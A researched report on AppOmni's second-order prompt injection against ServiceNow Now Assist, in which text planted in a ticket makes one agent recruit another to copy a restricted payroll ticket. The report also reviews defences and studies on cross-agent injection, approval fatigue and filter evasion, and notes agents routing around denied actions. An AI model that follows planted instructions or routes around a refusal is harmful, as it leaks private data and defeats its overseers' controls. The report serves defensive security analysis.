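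TechRadar went further, reporting that ServiceNow "won't be making any changes". It credited The Hacker News, but neither that article nor AppOmni's contains such a statement. TechRadar's writer may have inferred it from "works as intended", which suggests there is nothing to fix. ServiceNow released role masking, which limits an agent to some of the invoking user's roles, in December 2025, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. There is no evidence that AppOmni's findings prompted this, but TechRadar's line is poor evidence of what ServiceNow said or planned.

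Costello himself told the press that he had not found a bug in the AI, and that certain default settings made this "expected behavior". He meant this as a criticism of the defaults. He and ServiceNow seem to agree that the software worked as designed but to disagree about whether the design was acceptable.

### What "intended" could cover

When a security team calls a reported behaviour intended, it usually means the software did what its designers specified and there is no coding error to patch, though the team may not be happy with the result. ServiceNow could have meant that it intended to let agents call on one another, to let an agent act with its user's permissions, or to let text in a ticket trigger all this.

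ServiceNow clearly designed its agents to call on one another. It lists collaborating with other agents on subtasks among the product's uses and advertises teams of agents on its product page. In documentation from October 2025, the company explains that the Orchestrator can pass tasks between agents wherever the process began. As of September 2026, it still describes the Orchestrator as coordinating collaboration between agents.

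Agent discovery is useful because without it, Owen would have to know which agent can do what, or Ruth would have to plan the combinations in advance. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and most requests don't arrive sorted by agent.

Agents also use the invoking user's permissions by design. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, dated 11 September 2025, describes two identities that an agent can run under. The default is a "dynamic user", which is whoever invoked the agent. ServiceNow recommends this unless a customer has a specific need for an "AI user", a separate account with fixed roles that may have greater privileges than the person making the request.

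If the record management agent always ran under an AI user that could read every incident, Nadia might get her colleagues' salaries just by asking in the chat. This example doesn't show how well the default works when Ruth invokes the agent.

Nobody seems to have argued that a ticket's text should be able to start a discovery. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (March 2026) calls prompt injection "a type of security attack" that aims to reach restricted information or "cause unintended behaviors". Costello's planted text fits this definition well, since it got an agent to copy a description that the text's author couldn't read. If ServiceNow called that outcome intended, it would contradict its own documentation.

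MdKamranA, a ServiceNow employee, takes a similar view in *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, writing that when agents can modify tickets without approval, "each input becomes a potential attack vector". The article also describes a filter that ServiceNow plans to build. If someone tells an agent that a manager has approved a $10,000 reimbursement, the filter would check the company's records for the approval rather than accept the claim, and would block the request if there was none. The article is not a formal reply to AppOmni, but this approach is hard to reconcile with letting Nadia's ticket direct Ruth's agents.

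ServiceNow was most plausibly defending agent discovery and the use of the invoking user's permissions, and it probably regards planted text as an attack that other controls should catch. That position is coherent, since a mail server also works as intended when it delivers a phishing email, even though its makers don't approve of phishing.

But ServiceNow controls more of the process than the makers of a mail server do. It built the agent that read the ticket, the component that found a second agent and the second agent itself. In its October 2025 documentation, ServiceNow also says the Orchestrator enforces governance rules so that agents meet security standards. It doesn't list those rules there or say whether any of them checks that a request for help came from the user's task rather than from text an agent read. In Costello's test, no such check stopped the second agent from joining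 in.

### The controls customers had, and the argument from choice

ServiceNow can also argue that its customers had the means to prevent the attack. It hasn't publicly made this argument in reply to AppOmni, so this account relies on more general documents. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (April 2026) says that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define". The same ACLs apply to them as to everything else on the platform, and customers can add further controls over who invokes an agent, what it can reach and what it does.

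Several of these controls existed before AppOmni published its findings. The access control guidance from September 2025 recommends supervised mode for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. Ruth could also have put the two agents in separate teams, or made the record management agent undiscoverable. AppOmni accepts that customers could control the settings that made the attack possible.

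ServiceNow could have imposed the safer settings on everyone, but customers have different needs. If a company publishes five agents that only search help articles, discovery makes them more useful and gives an attacker very little. A hospital whose agents edit staff records might reasonably want discovery off and a person approving every change. At a busy help desk, though, approving every change could take up much of the time the agents were supposed to save. In its FAQ on AI agents, ServiceNow favours "human on the loop" systems, in which people mostly monitor the agents and step in when necessary.

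ServiceNow employee Ashley Snyder explains why the protections in Guardian, the company's prompt injection filter, aren't all on by default. She writes that ServiceNow wants to give customers "choice and flexibility", and that filters based on language models sometimes block harmless content. By default, Guardian logs suspected prompt injections but doesn't block them. ServiceNow advises customers to review the logs for a while before they turn on blocking.

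False alarms could be a nuisance on a help desk. If an employee pastes a suspicious email into a ticket, the email may contain a prompt injection. With blocking on, Owen might get an error message when he asks for a summary of that ticket, which needs quick attention. A bank might be more willing to accept this than a small retailer. MdKamranA adds that customers can set the filter's sensitivity to low, medium or high, and can replace ServiceNow's filter with one from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

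The logging default also affects how much Costello's test shows about the filter. AppOmni reports that the protection was on throughout, but not whether it was set to block. In its default mode, Guardian could have detected the planted text, logged it and let the agent continue.

The argument that customers should be able to choose is weaker for discovery than for Guardian. It justifies offering a setting, but not any particular default. Customers also need to know what they are choosing between. With Guardian, ServiceNow explains the disadvantages of both options, noting that blocking can stop legitimate work and the filter can miss attacks. The documentation for the discovery setting gives administrators no comparable explanation.

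### What the documentation update added

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow updated its "on-platform documentation to provide clarity on the difference". AppOmni doesn't say which page changed or what the difference is between. It might be between supervised and autonomous tools, or between an agent's two possible identities, but that is a guess. CyberScoop reports that the update clarified configuration options. The Hacker News reports that it stated potential risks more clearly, and TechRadar repeats this, crediting The Hacker News.

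AppOmni's article of 19 November 2025 described the update as finished, so any new warning should have been in place by then. "On-platform" may mean help text inside the product, which ServiceNow's public documentation wouldn't necessarily repeat. But many administrators would look at the public pages, and comparing versions from before and after the article gives some idea of what they could have learned there.

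As of March 2026, ServiceNow had not added a warning to its definition of "discoverable", the obvious place for one. The wording was still the same as in *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* from May 2025.

Another natural place for a warning is *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, the guide that Ruth would follow to offer an agent through a chat assistant. ServiceNow updated it on 23 November 2025, four days after AppOmni's article. Following the guide, Ruth chooses which assistants may invoke the agent, sets the messages that users see while it works, and switches it on. The guide doesn't mention that agents in the same assistant may end up in one team, though Ruth could create the risk at this step without noticing.

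The guidance on access control has changed much more. The September 2025 version covers who may invoke an agent, which identity it runs under and when to use supervised mode. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, dated 1 September 2026, adds role filtering, which does the same job as role masking, and a stricter default for access on new systems. It also explains that "high-privileged users" may invoke agents that shouldn't run with high privileges. This closely resembles Costello's test, in which an administrator started a simple categorising agent. But ServiceNow presents this as a matter of giving each agent only the access it needs, and doesn't mention planted text or recruitment.

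The September 2026 version also leaves out the advice on supervised mode. ServiceNow still describes that mode elsewhere in its documentation, but an administrator who relied on this guide alone would miss one of AppOmni's main recommendations.

ServiceNow comes closest to stating the danger in *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, from March 2026. It says that without role masking, agents inherit all the invoking user's roles, "potentially increasing the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure". Costello had reported an escalation of this kind, in which an agent gave a malicious user the admin role. But the warning concerns a feature that ServiceNow released after AppOmni's article, so it probably isn't the update AppOmni described. ServiceNow also doesn't explain how the escalation might happen.

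The dates on these pages are only a rough guide. Another copy of *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* has the September 2025 date but covers role masking, which came out that December, so ServiceNow must have edited at least one page without changing its date. It could have added or removed a warning on other pages in the same way.

By late 2026, Ruth could have learned from several public pages that Guardian sometimes misses prompt injection attacks, that agents seek help from other agents, and that an agent working for her may inherit all her roles. She would still have had to work out for herself that a ticket from Nadia could combine the three. The September 2026 version of *Agentic AI security and governance* lists six security topics, including prompt injection and agents from other providers, but has no entry on a company's own agents recruiting one another.

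## AppOmni's position that the configuration is at fault

AppOmni agrees with ServiceNow that the agents behaved as designed. The disagreement is over whether the default settings were safe to begin with.

Costello told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it didn't involve a bug. ServiceNow could patch a bug for every customer, but behaviour that follows from a setting continues until someone changes it. He also said that the settings "are easy to overlook", and that organisations not examining them closely are "likely already at risk". The claim that they are easy to overlook is well supported, since Ruth could connect two agents just by publishing both to one assistant. The claim about risk is harder to judge, because it depends on whether some agent in the team can make harmful changes without approval, and AppOmni didn't publish the execution modes of the tools in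 its test.

AppOmni also argues that secure configuration matters as much as protections written into an agent's prompt, and sometimes works better. For example, a developer might add a sentence telling the agent to ignore any instructions it finds in tickets, but the model may not follow it. A team setting works outside the model, so if the record management agent isn't in the categorising agent's team, the Orchestrator can't choose it, whatever the ticket contains.

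AppOmni's reasoning is sound, but Costello doesn't report repeating his test with each recommended setting or with stronger wording in the agents' instructions.

### AppOmni's commercial interest

AppOmni launched a product called AgentGuard on the day it published the research. AgentGuard monitors Now Assist agents, and AppOmni says it can also block prompt injections and quarantine malicious users. The research article promotes AgentGuard in its opening summary, its advice on monitoring and its conclusion. Existing customers get it at no additional cost, according to AppOmni's press release, but an alarming discovery could still attract new ones.

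AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its account, though not to dismiss it. Three of its four main remedies are settings that any ServiceNow customer can change without buying anything. The interest matters most for the fourth, monitoring, where AppOmni recommends its own product and gives no figures for how many attacks the product catches or how many false alarms it raises.

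ServiceNow also has a financial tie to AppOmni through its venture arm, which took part in a $40 million funding round for the company, according to SecurityWeek's *SaaS Application Security Firm AppOmni Raises $40 Million*.

### Supervised mode and the people who approve

AppOmni recommends supervised mode for powerful tools, including any that create, read, update or delete records or send email. In the two-ticket attack, the record management agent would then need the administrator's approval before changing INC0000002. If the administrator refused, the ordinary user would not see the text of INC0000001.

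Whether she would refuse depends partly on what the request shows. If it shows only the tool and the ticket number, the update looks like the job she asked for, because she asked for work on INC0000002 and that is the ticket the agent would update. She may wonder why the new description contains other people's salaries if she can see all of it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

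In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 43.3% when the prompt showed exactly what the tool would do, and 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. With a version that summed up the consequence in a sentence or two, they approved 24.2%, although the study was too small to show that this was better than the log. In the two-ticket attack, Ruth might learn from such a summary that the new description comes from the payroll ticket and that Nadia will be able to read it.

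These volunteers had some advantages over Ruth. Their only job was to review requests, and every other request was unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary work, with 1,053 paid testers using Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

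Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ruth would. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request to update the right ticket isn't.

Other research suggests that practice may not help much. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell by 22%. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

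In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, which is a problem for a safeguard that relies on administrators. Warnings worked best when they interrupted people and were easy to check.

Even a correct refusal may not end the attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result another way. If Ruth refuses the change to the description, the planted text is still in the model's input. The agent might try to put the salaries in a comment instead, and it would need her approval only if the commenting tool were also supervised.

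Supervised mode is still worth having because it gives Ruth a chance to refuse, which autonomous tools would not. Suppose Nadia has to copy five tickets before she finds anything useful, and Ruth refuses each harmful request with the 13.6% probability from Anthropic's test. If the decisions are independent, the chance that Ruth refuses at least one is 1 − 0.864^5, or about 52%. One refusal might be enough to make Ruth open the ticket, which has Nadia's name on it.

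The main drawback of the full log is that decisions take longer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision with the ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full log. At those speeds, a help desk with 200 approvals a day would spend about 54 minutes on them with the ordinary prompt, or just over two hours with the log.

AppOmni's advice covers nearly every tool a help desk agent uses, since almost all of them read or change records. Ruth might do better to follow it selectively. She could let the categorising agent fill in its three fields without approval, and require approval only for tools that can rewrite descriptions, assign roles or send email. She would then see few requests, and one that appeared during routine categorisation would stand out. Anthropic's usage data gives this idea some support. Its users approve 97% of individual permission prompts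 but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, not its safety.

### Keeping the override property off

Keeping the override property off preserves whatever approval steps Ruth has set up. The property is off by default, so keeping it off would probably have changed nothing in Costello's test. The remedy is easy to follow, though, because Ruth only has to check one value. With the property off, companies that want long workflows to run unattended, perhaps overnight, have to make the necessary tools autonomous one at a time. This is slower, but it gives someone a reason to consider each tool.

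### Splitting agents into narrow teams

AppOmni advises customers to divide their agents into teams that can each do one specific task "and nothing more". A harmless agent that reads a ticket containing planted instructions then can't call on a powerful agent in another team. Unlike human approval, this protection doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert.

How well it works depends on where she draws the lines. Suppose she has published four agents:

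- The categorising agent reads tickets and changes three fields.
- A summary agent reads tickets and summarises them in the chat.
- The record management agent reads and changes almost any ticket.
- The email agent writes and sends messages but doesn't read tickets.

This example assumes that all the agents' tools run autonomously and that any agent able to read one ticket can read the others. If all four agents are in one team, a planted ticket can cause them to copy the payroll text into Nadia's ticket or email it to an outside address, whichever of the three ticket-reading agents opens the planted ticket.

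Ruth could split the agents by power, with the categorising and summary agents in one team and the record management and email agents in the other. Or she could split them by job, pairing the categorising agent with the email agent so that employees hear how the help desk has classified their tickets, and the summary agent with the record management agent to help technicians resolve those tickets.

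| Agent that reads the planted ticket | What the attacker can do if Ruth splits by power | What the attacker can do if Ruth splits by job |
|---|---|---|
| Categorising agent | Neither copy nor email | Email the payroll text out |
| Summary agent | Neither copy nor email | Copy the text into Nadia's ticket |
| Record management agent | Copy or email | Copy the text into Nadia's ticket |

Splitting by power would have stopped Costello's test, which began with the categorising agent. But the record management agent can copy the text on its own, and under this split it also has the email agent in its team. If technicians often use the record management agent, Nadia only has to wait for one of them to do so. With a split by job, every starting point allows one kind of theft but not both.

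AppOmni wants each team to have a single task and harmless agents to be kept away from powerful ones. These aims conflict when a single task needs both kinds of agent, as when one categorises a ticket and another emails the employee about it. Ruth could put the email agent in its own team, which would prevent the thefts by email in the table, but staff would then have to ask for each message separately.

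Narrow teams also need upkeep, because Ruth would have to check the default grouping whenever she published another agent. Separation limits an attacker to what the agents in one team can do, but AppOmni acknowledges that some risk remains.

### Monitoring what agents did

AppOmni's last remedy is to watch for agents that depart from their original task, by comparing the first request with the tools that the agents went on to use. ServiceNow already stores most of what this requires. Nair, in *You built an AI Agent. Now prove it works*, a guide by a ServiceNow employee, describes the main tables:

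- `sn_aia_execution_plan` has one row for each run, with the agent, the user, what started the run, its status and its times.
- `sn_aia_execution_task` has a row for each step, including the Orchestrator's choice of agent and each agent's choice of tool.
- `sn_aia_tools_execution` holds the exact request sent to each tool and the response.

ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation parser tool* describes a way to extract the user's first request from these logs, along with each tool's inputs, outputs and execution mode. ServiceNow offers it for measuring how well agents perform, but a security team would want much the same data.

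For the two-ticket attack, the logs should contain a request for routine work on INC0000002, then a lookup of INC0000001 and a change to the description of INC0000002. Categorising a ticket doesn't normally involve a second ticket or a change to the description, so an investigator who opened this run would have good reason to look further. The response from the first lookup should also contain the planted text, even if the later update erased it from the ticket.

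That evidence may not last, however. ServiceNow's reference page lists a 13-month retention period for tool execution records, but Nair cites community reports of about 13 days. If the shorter figure is right, a company that discovered the theft a month later would have lost the exact requests and responses. A customer also reports, in the forum post *Execution Plan for AI Agent is not included the related record*, that the field linking a run to its ticket stays empty when someone starts the agent from the Now Assist panel. A search by ticket could therefore miss the runs that Owen and Ruth start there.

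Logs are also little use unless someone reads them in time. The sample run in Nair's guide takes 16 seconds for three steps. At that speed, the payroll text would be in Nadia's ticket before a person could respond to an alert, so only an automatic block could prevent the theft. That block would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary cooperation. If Owen asks for help with a ticket and an agent also updates a duplicate of it, the log shows a second ticket, just as it does in an attack.

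Quarantining a user also creates a risk of locking out the victim, which would happen if the system targeted whoever invoked the agent. The run belongs to Ruth because she started it, but Nadia wrote the instructions. AppOmni doesn't explain how AgentGuard identifies the author of a planted ticket.

### Why the kill switch would miss it

The "kill switch" that ServiceNow added in 2026 looks for agents that run repeatedly on the same tickets, not for such attacks. These repeated runs can happen when the conditions are wrong on a trigger, which starts an agent automatically when, for example, someone creates a ticket. Each run uses "assists", the units in which ServiceNow charges for AI, and Chen presents the kill switch as a way to protect them.

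ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* gives the default thresholds. The kill switch reacts only when a trigger has fired five or more times on each of at least 25 tickets within 24 hours, which takes a minimum of 125 runs. A daily job first sends a warning email. By default, only further emails follow. If an administrator has switched on enforcement, ServiceNow disables the trigger on the third consecutive day, after at least 375 runs.

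An attack using a single poisoned ticket needs only one run. In Costello's test, a person started the agent, so no trigger fired and the kill switch would not have counted the run. Even if a trigger had started it, it would have taken 124 more runs to reach the first warning. ServiceNow's alert for sudden spikes in assists wouldn't help either. According to Chen, a run with 9 to 20 tools uses 150 assists, and the alert requires at least 5,000.

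ServiceNow has a separate manual kill switch. Fortune (2026) describes a May demonstration in which a simulated alert showed that an agent had received hidden instructions to set shipping prices to $1. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions and opened a security incident. The switch could limit the damage from a planted ticket, but only after something had detected the attack.

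## The position that settings cannot cure prompt injection

ServiceNow's documentation and AppOmni's advice both treat the customer's settings as the remedy. Other security specialists think settings can only limit the damage, because the weakness is in the language model. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all language models. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they run on current language models. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks there may never be a complete fix. None of them was writing about Costello's test, but their arguments apply to it.

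### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer fixes the database command first and supplies the user's input as a separate value, which the database never runs as a command. A language model has no separate place for that input. Developers can mark a ticket's text as data or train a model to favour their instructions, but David C argues that such measures only make an attack less likely to work.

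He prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. In Costello's test, the agents were the deputies and the ordinary user benefited. Developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends safeguards in conventional software that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model writes. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

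Some of AppOmni's remedies, such as separate teams, meet this standard. The disagreement is about the risk that remains after Ruth has chosen every setting well. Even when it is alone in its team, the record management agent reads text that other people wrote and can rewrite tickets.

### Meta's rule and the two tickets

Meta published its rule on 31 October 2025, less than three weeks before AppOmni's article. Under it, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

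Costello's two agents had all three properties between them:

| Property | In Costello's test | How to remove it | What the help desk would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The ordinary user wrote INC0000002 | Let agents read only trusted authors' text | Help with most tickets |
| Private data | The administrator's agents could read INC0000001 | Let the agents open only the ticket named in the request | Comparisons with other tickets |
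| Changes or messages | An agent could rewrite INC0000002 | Block such changes or require approval | Unattended updates |

An agent that categorises tickets can most easily give up the second property. It needs only the ticket in question and the lists of categories and equipment. If software enforced that limit, the lookup of INC0000001 would fail and the agent would have nothing to copy. None of the settings AppOmni recommends enforces it, and neither do ACLs, because they depend on the user's account rather than the task.

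The rule is easy to misapply to a group of agents. Ruth might decide that the categorising agent lacks the third property because it can change only three fields. Meta reasons similarly about an email agent that can write only to trusted recipients. She might also decide that the record management agent lacks the first property because its request comes from another agent, not a stranger. Both agents would then pass, although together they can carry out the whole attack.

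She would have to apply the rule to everything that can follow from one request, including any agent the Orchestrator might add.

### Choosing the steps before reading the ticket

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees.

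In the "plan-then-execute" design, the model lists its tool calls before it sees any untrusted data. If Ruth asked for INC0000002 to be categorised, the plan might be to fetch that ticket, choose the three values and update the three fields. The planted text would arrive too late to add a lookup of INC0000001 or a search for another agent. It could still make the model choose the wrong category, but that is a much smaller problem. The design suits this agent well because ServiceNow's instructions already prescribe almost the same steps every time.

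Another design, "map-reduce", would suit a search for duplicate tickets. A model without tools reads each ticket separately and answers only yes or no on whether the ticket reports the same fault. Conventional software then collects the answers. An instruction planted in one ticket could make the model answer wrongly about that ticket, but it couldn't affect how the model reads the others.

Choosing the steps in advance is much harder when Owen asks an agent to resolve a ticket, because a ticket is itself a request. If Nadia writes that she needs a replacement scanner, the agent should probably help her order one, but it shouldn't help if she asks for the text of INC0000001. Both requests would come from the same person in the same field, and the agent can't choose the right steps until it has read them.

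Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. Their designs gain security by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks. Ruth also couldn't adopt most of these designs by changing a setting. ServiceNow would have to change how its agents work, or her company would have to build its own agents.

### How Now Assist Guardian works

For tasks that need more freedom, a company can have a second model look for suspicious text. ServiceNow's filter, Guardian, checks requests to the language model and its responses as they occur. ServiceNow says Guardian detects injections with a model trained on known styles, such as role playing, paraphrasing, repetition, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions.

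ServiceNow's documents differ on which model Guardian uses for detection. The overview page says Guardian is built on ServiceNow's own small language model, while the undated *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* names Virtue AI's VirtueGuard-Text-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. ServiceNow may have replaced the detector.

In either case, one language model checks another's input and output. ServiceNow warns that Guardian may miss some attempts because its model is probabilistic and attackers' techniques change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about filters in general. Attackers now have to deceive two models, which is harder, but the second model does not guarantee protection.

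Costello's text would have been hard for such a filter to catch. It didn't tell the agent to ignore anything, and of the styles ServiceNow lists, persuasion is probably the closest. The request to the second agent may have been even harder to catch. A technician might ask an agent to "read this ticket and update that one" on any working day, so a filter that checked only this request would have little basis for flagging it.

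Attackers can also adapt, and David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction that a filter has learned to recognise. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cites a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adjusted to the defences usually beat them. A filter's score on a fixed set of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against a persistent attacker.

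### Whether Guardian blocks by default

AppOmni doesn't say whether Guardian was set to log or to block during Costello's test. If it was set to block, it missed the attack.

The default at the time was probably logging. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2025), dated 31 July, describes blocking as an optional addition.

The later default is less clear. A new version of the same guide, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026), dated 12 March, gives the default as "block and log" at medium severity, which flags clear or moderate attempts. But the Guardian overview, updated the same day, still says that the filter logs by default and that customers can turn on blocking. The new guide is also inconsistent, since its screenshot caption describes a system with only logging selected. ServiceNow may have changed the default without updating every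 page, or the change may apply only to some customers, so Ruth would have to check her own system.

Even the stricter default has exceptions. According to the March guide, detection is on by default for all Now Assist skills (packaged AI functions, such as summarising a ticket) except Platform skills and custom ones, which administrators can configure themselves. If Ruth's company built its own skill for reading tickets, she shouldn't assume Guardian was checking it. The guide doesn't explain whether AI agents count as skills, so it's harder to tell whether the default covers the kind of attack AppOmni described.

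### How often injections pass between agents

AppOmni published no success rate, but other researchers have measured similar attacks on systems they assembled themselves.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source frameworks for groups of agents, using OpenAI and Google models from 2024. A user asked the agents to open a web page containing a false error message. One agent reported the error, and the component coordinating the agents treated the report as a reason to run the attacker's code. This happened 45–64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Older styles of injection worked at most 1% of the time on the same systems.

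The false error worked because the coordinating component trusted the first agent's report. Something similar could have happened in Costello's test if the categorising agent passed on the attacker's goal as an ordinary request for help. Triedman and colleagues also saw attacks succeed after one agent refused to take part, because the system found another way to finish the task.

In an earlier study, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested text that tells each agent to copy it to the next. They paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack and ran them on chains of agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent could see only part of the earlier conversation, text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, but self-copying text could spread further. Costello's attack needed only two agents, so it didn't require copying.

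Lee and Tiwari also tested defences. One way of marking text from other agents stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after the researchers adapted their attack. Combining this marking with labels showing which agent had written each message stopped all the attacks, although the researchers didn't report a similar attempt to defeat the combination.

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the two-ticket test in *OMNI-LEAK*. They built a system with a public table of employee information and a private table of social security numbers. Only privileged users could reach the private table, even through an agent. The attacker planted text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The attack counted as successful only if the social security numbers reached the attacker's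 email address. They tested five models, with 3,000 runs each.

When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers about once in every 34 to 56 requests. GPT-4.1 was ServiceNow's default model for coordinating agents in December 2025, but ServiceNow's agents have different instructions and tools from those in the experiment, so the rate for Now Assist could be much higher or lower. The experiment didn't include GPT-5.4, the Orchestrator's newer default.

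In another version, the planted text contained an instruction to copy the private data into the public table, much as Costello's text contained an instruction to copy one ticket into another. Naik and colleagues ran this version on a single database agent and on the same agent with an orchestrator above it. The table gives the average number of requests per successful attack, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. The ranges cover three database sizes.

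| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 250 or more | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 78–500 |

Most of these models leaked data without help from another agent, which supports the view that turning off discovery wouldn't cure prompt injection. The orchestrator made the attack easier with GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only with the orchestrator, but with Gemini it made little difference or even made the attack harder. A company therefore can't test one agent alone and assume the result holds for a team of agents.

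Mixing models can also make a system easier to attack. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every emailed-data attack when it ran the whole system. When the researchers gave the database agent the weaker GPT-4.1 mini and kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, a leak took only 6 to 16 requests. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious. ServiceNow also lets customers use one model for coordination and another for individual tools.

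### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models do resist these attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 949 tasks containing planted instructions. Without extra protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action only about 1–3% of the time.

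This is the best evidence against treating prompt injection as a permanent obstacle. A company may reduce its risk more by moving from GPT-4.1 to a recent model than by adjusting Guardian. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's result that the model is immune. The attacks in their test may have been too weak, and in large-scale testing, adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model.

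Low success rates can still matter on a busy system. Naik and colleagues estimate that an attack that works once in 500 requests could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. They presumably assume that each person makes one relevant request a day. Nadia's ticket would get fewer than 100 readers a day.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Developers can keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions, instead of relying on the model to resist prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system called CaMeL, which splits each agent into two models. The planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use. The second model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools.

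Protecting each agent in this way reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every remaining successful attack, one agent had put untrusted text into its request to another, whose planning model then read that text as an instruction from its user. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, protecting agents one at a time can't rule this out in a hierarchy of agents if any of their tools returns untrusted text.

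They closed the gap by splitting each request into an instruction that the next planning model can read and a sealed package of data that it can't. No attack succeeded against this version. In the two-ticket case, the planted text would have stayed sealed, so it could not have led to a request to look up INC0000001.

Checking only the sender of a request would be less useful. Paul and Nandy had agents sign their messages and attach a record of where each message came from. On a six-agent system using 2024 models, this cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. But in Costello's test the categorising agent did ask for help, so its signature would have been valid. The record would have helped only if it traced the request to Nadia's ticket and the software then refused the request for that reason.

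Strict separation makes agents less useful. On 112 ordinary workplace tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and sealing the data between agents lowered it by another 3.2. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total loss was about 14 points. The loss tended to shrink as models improved, so it may become easier to accept.

Telling agents to be suspicious can have a similar drawback. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) describes a simulated laboratory run by seven agents, one of which was sent a malicious instruction. The best defence, giving agents a false memory of having resisted an earlier attack, increased the share of runs without the harmful outcome from 76.7% to 90%. But the defences also tended to make agents refuse unusual, harmless requests, and a help desk receives many of those.

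### Limiting damage as ordinary security

Defenders of settings can reply that security measures rarely cure a problem. Companies know that some employees will click on phishing links, so they limit what one stolen account can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) takes this approach to agents. It advises companies to treat the text an agent reads as untrusted and to judge a system by its "blast radius", the harm still possible after all the controls have worked.

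In one of its examples, text in a code repository tells an agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack. The agent may waste some time, but nothing harmful reaches the company's customers.

This is a good reply to anyone who would reject settings because they are imperfect. David C wouldn't disagree, since he also recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. But the reply holds only if the remaining damage is small. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't change the fact that it has read sensitive records, and that the information may get out another way. If Ruth's agents can read every ticket in the company whenever they work for her, her settings have to block every way that text could reach Nadia.

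## Whether the invoking user's permissions limit the damage

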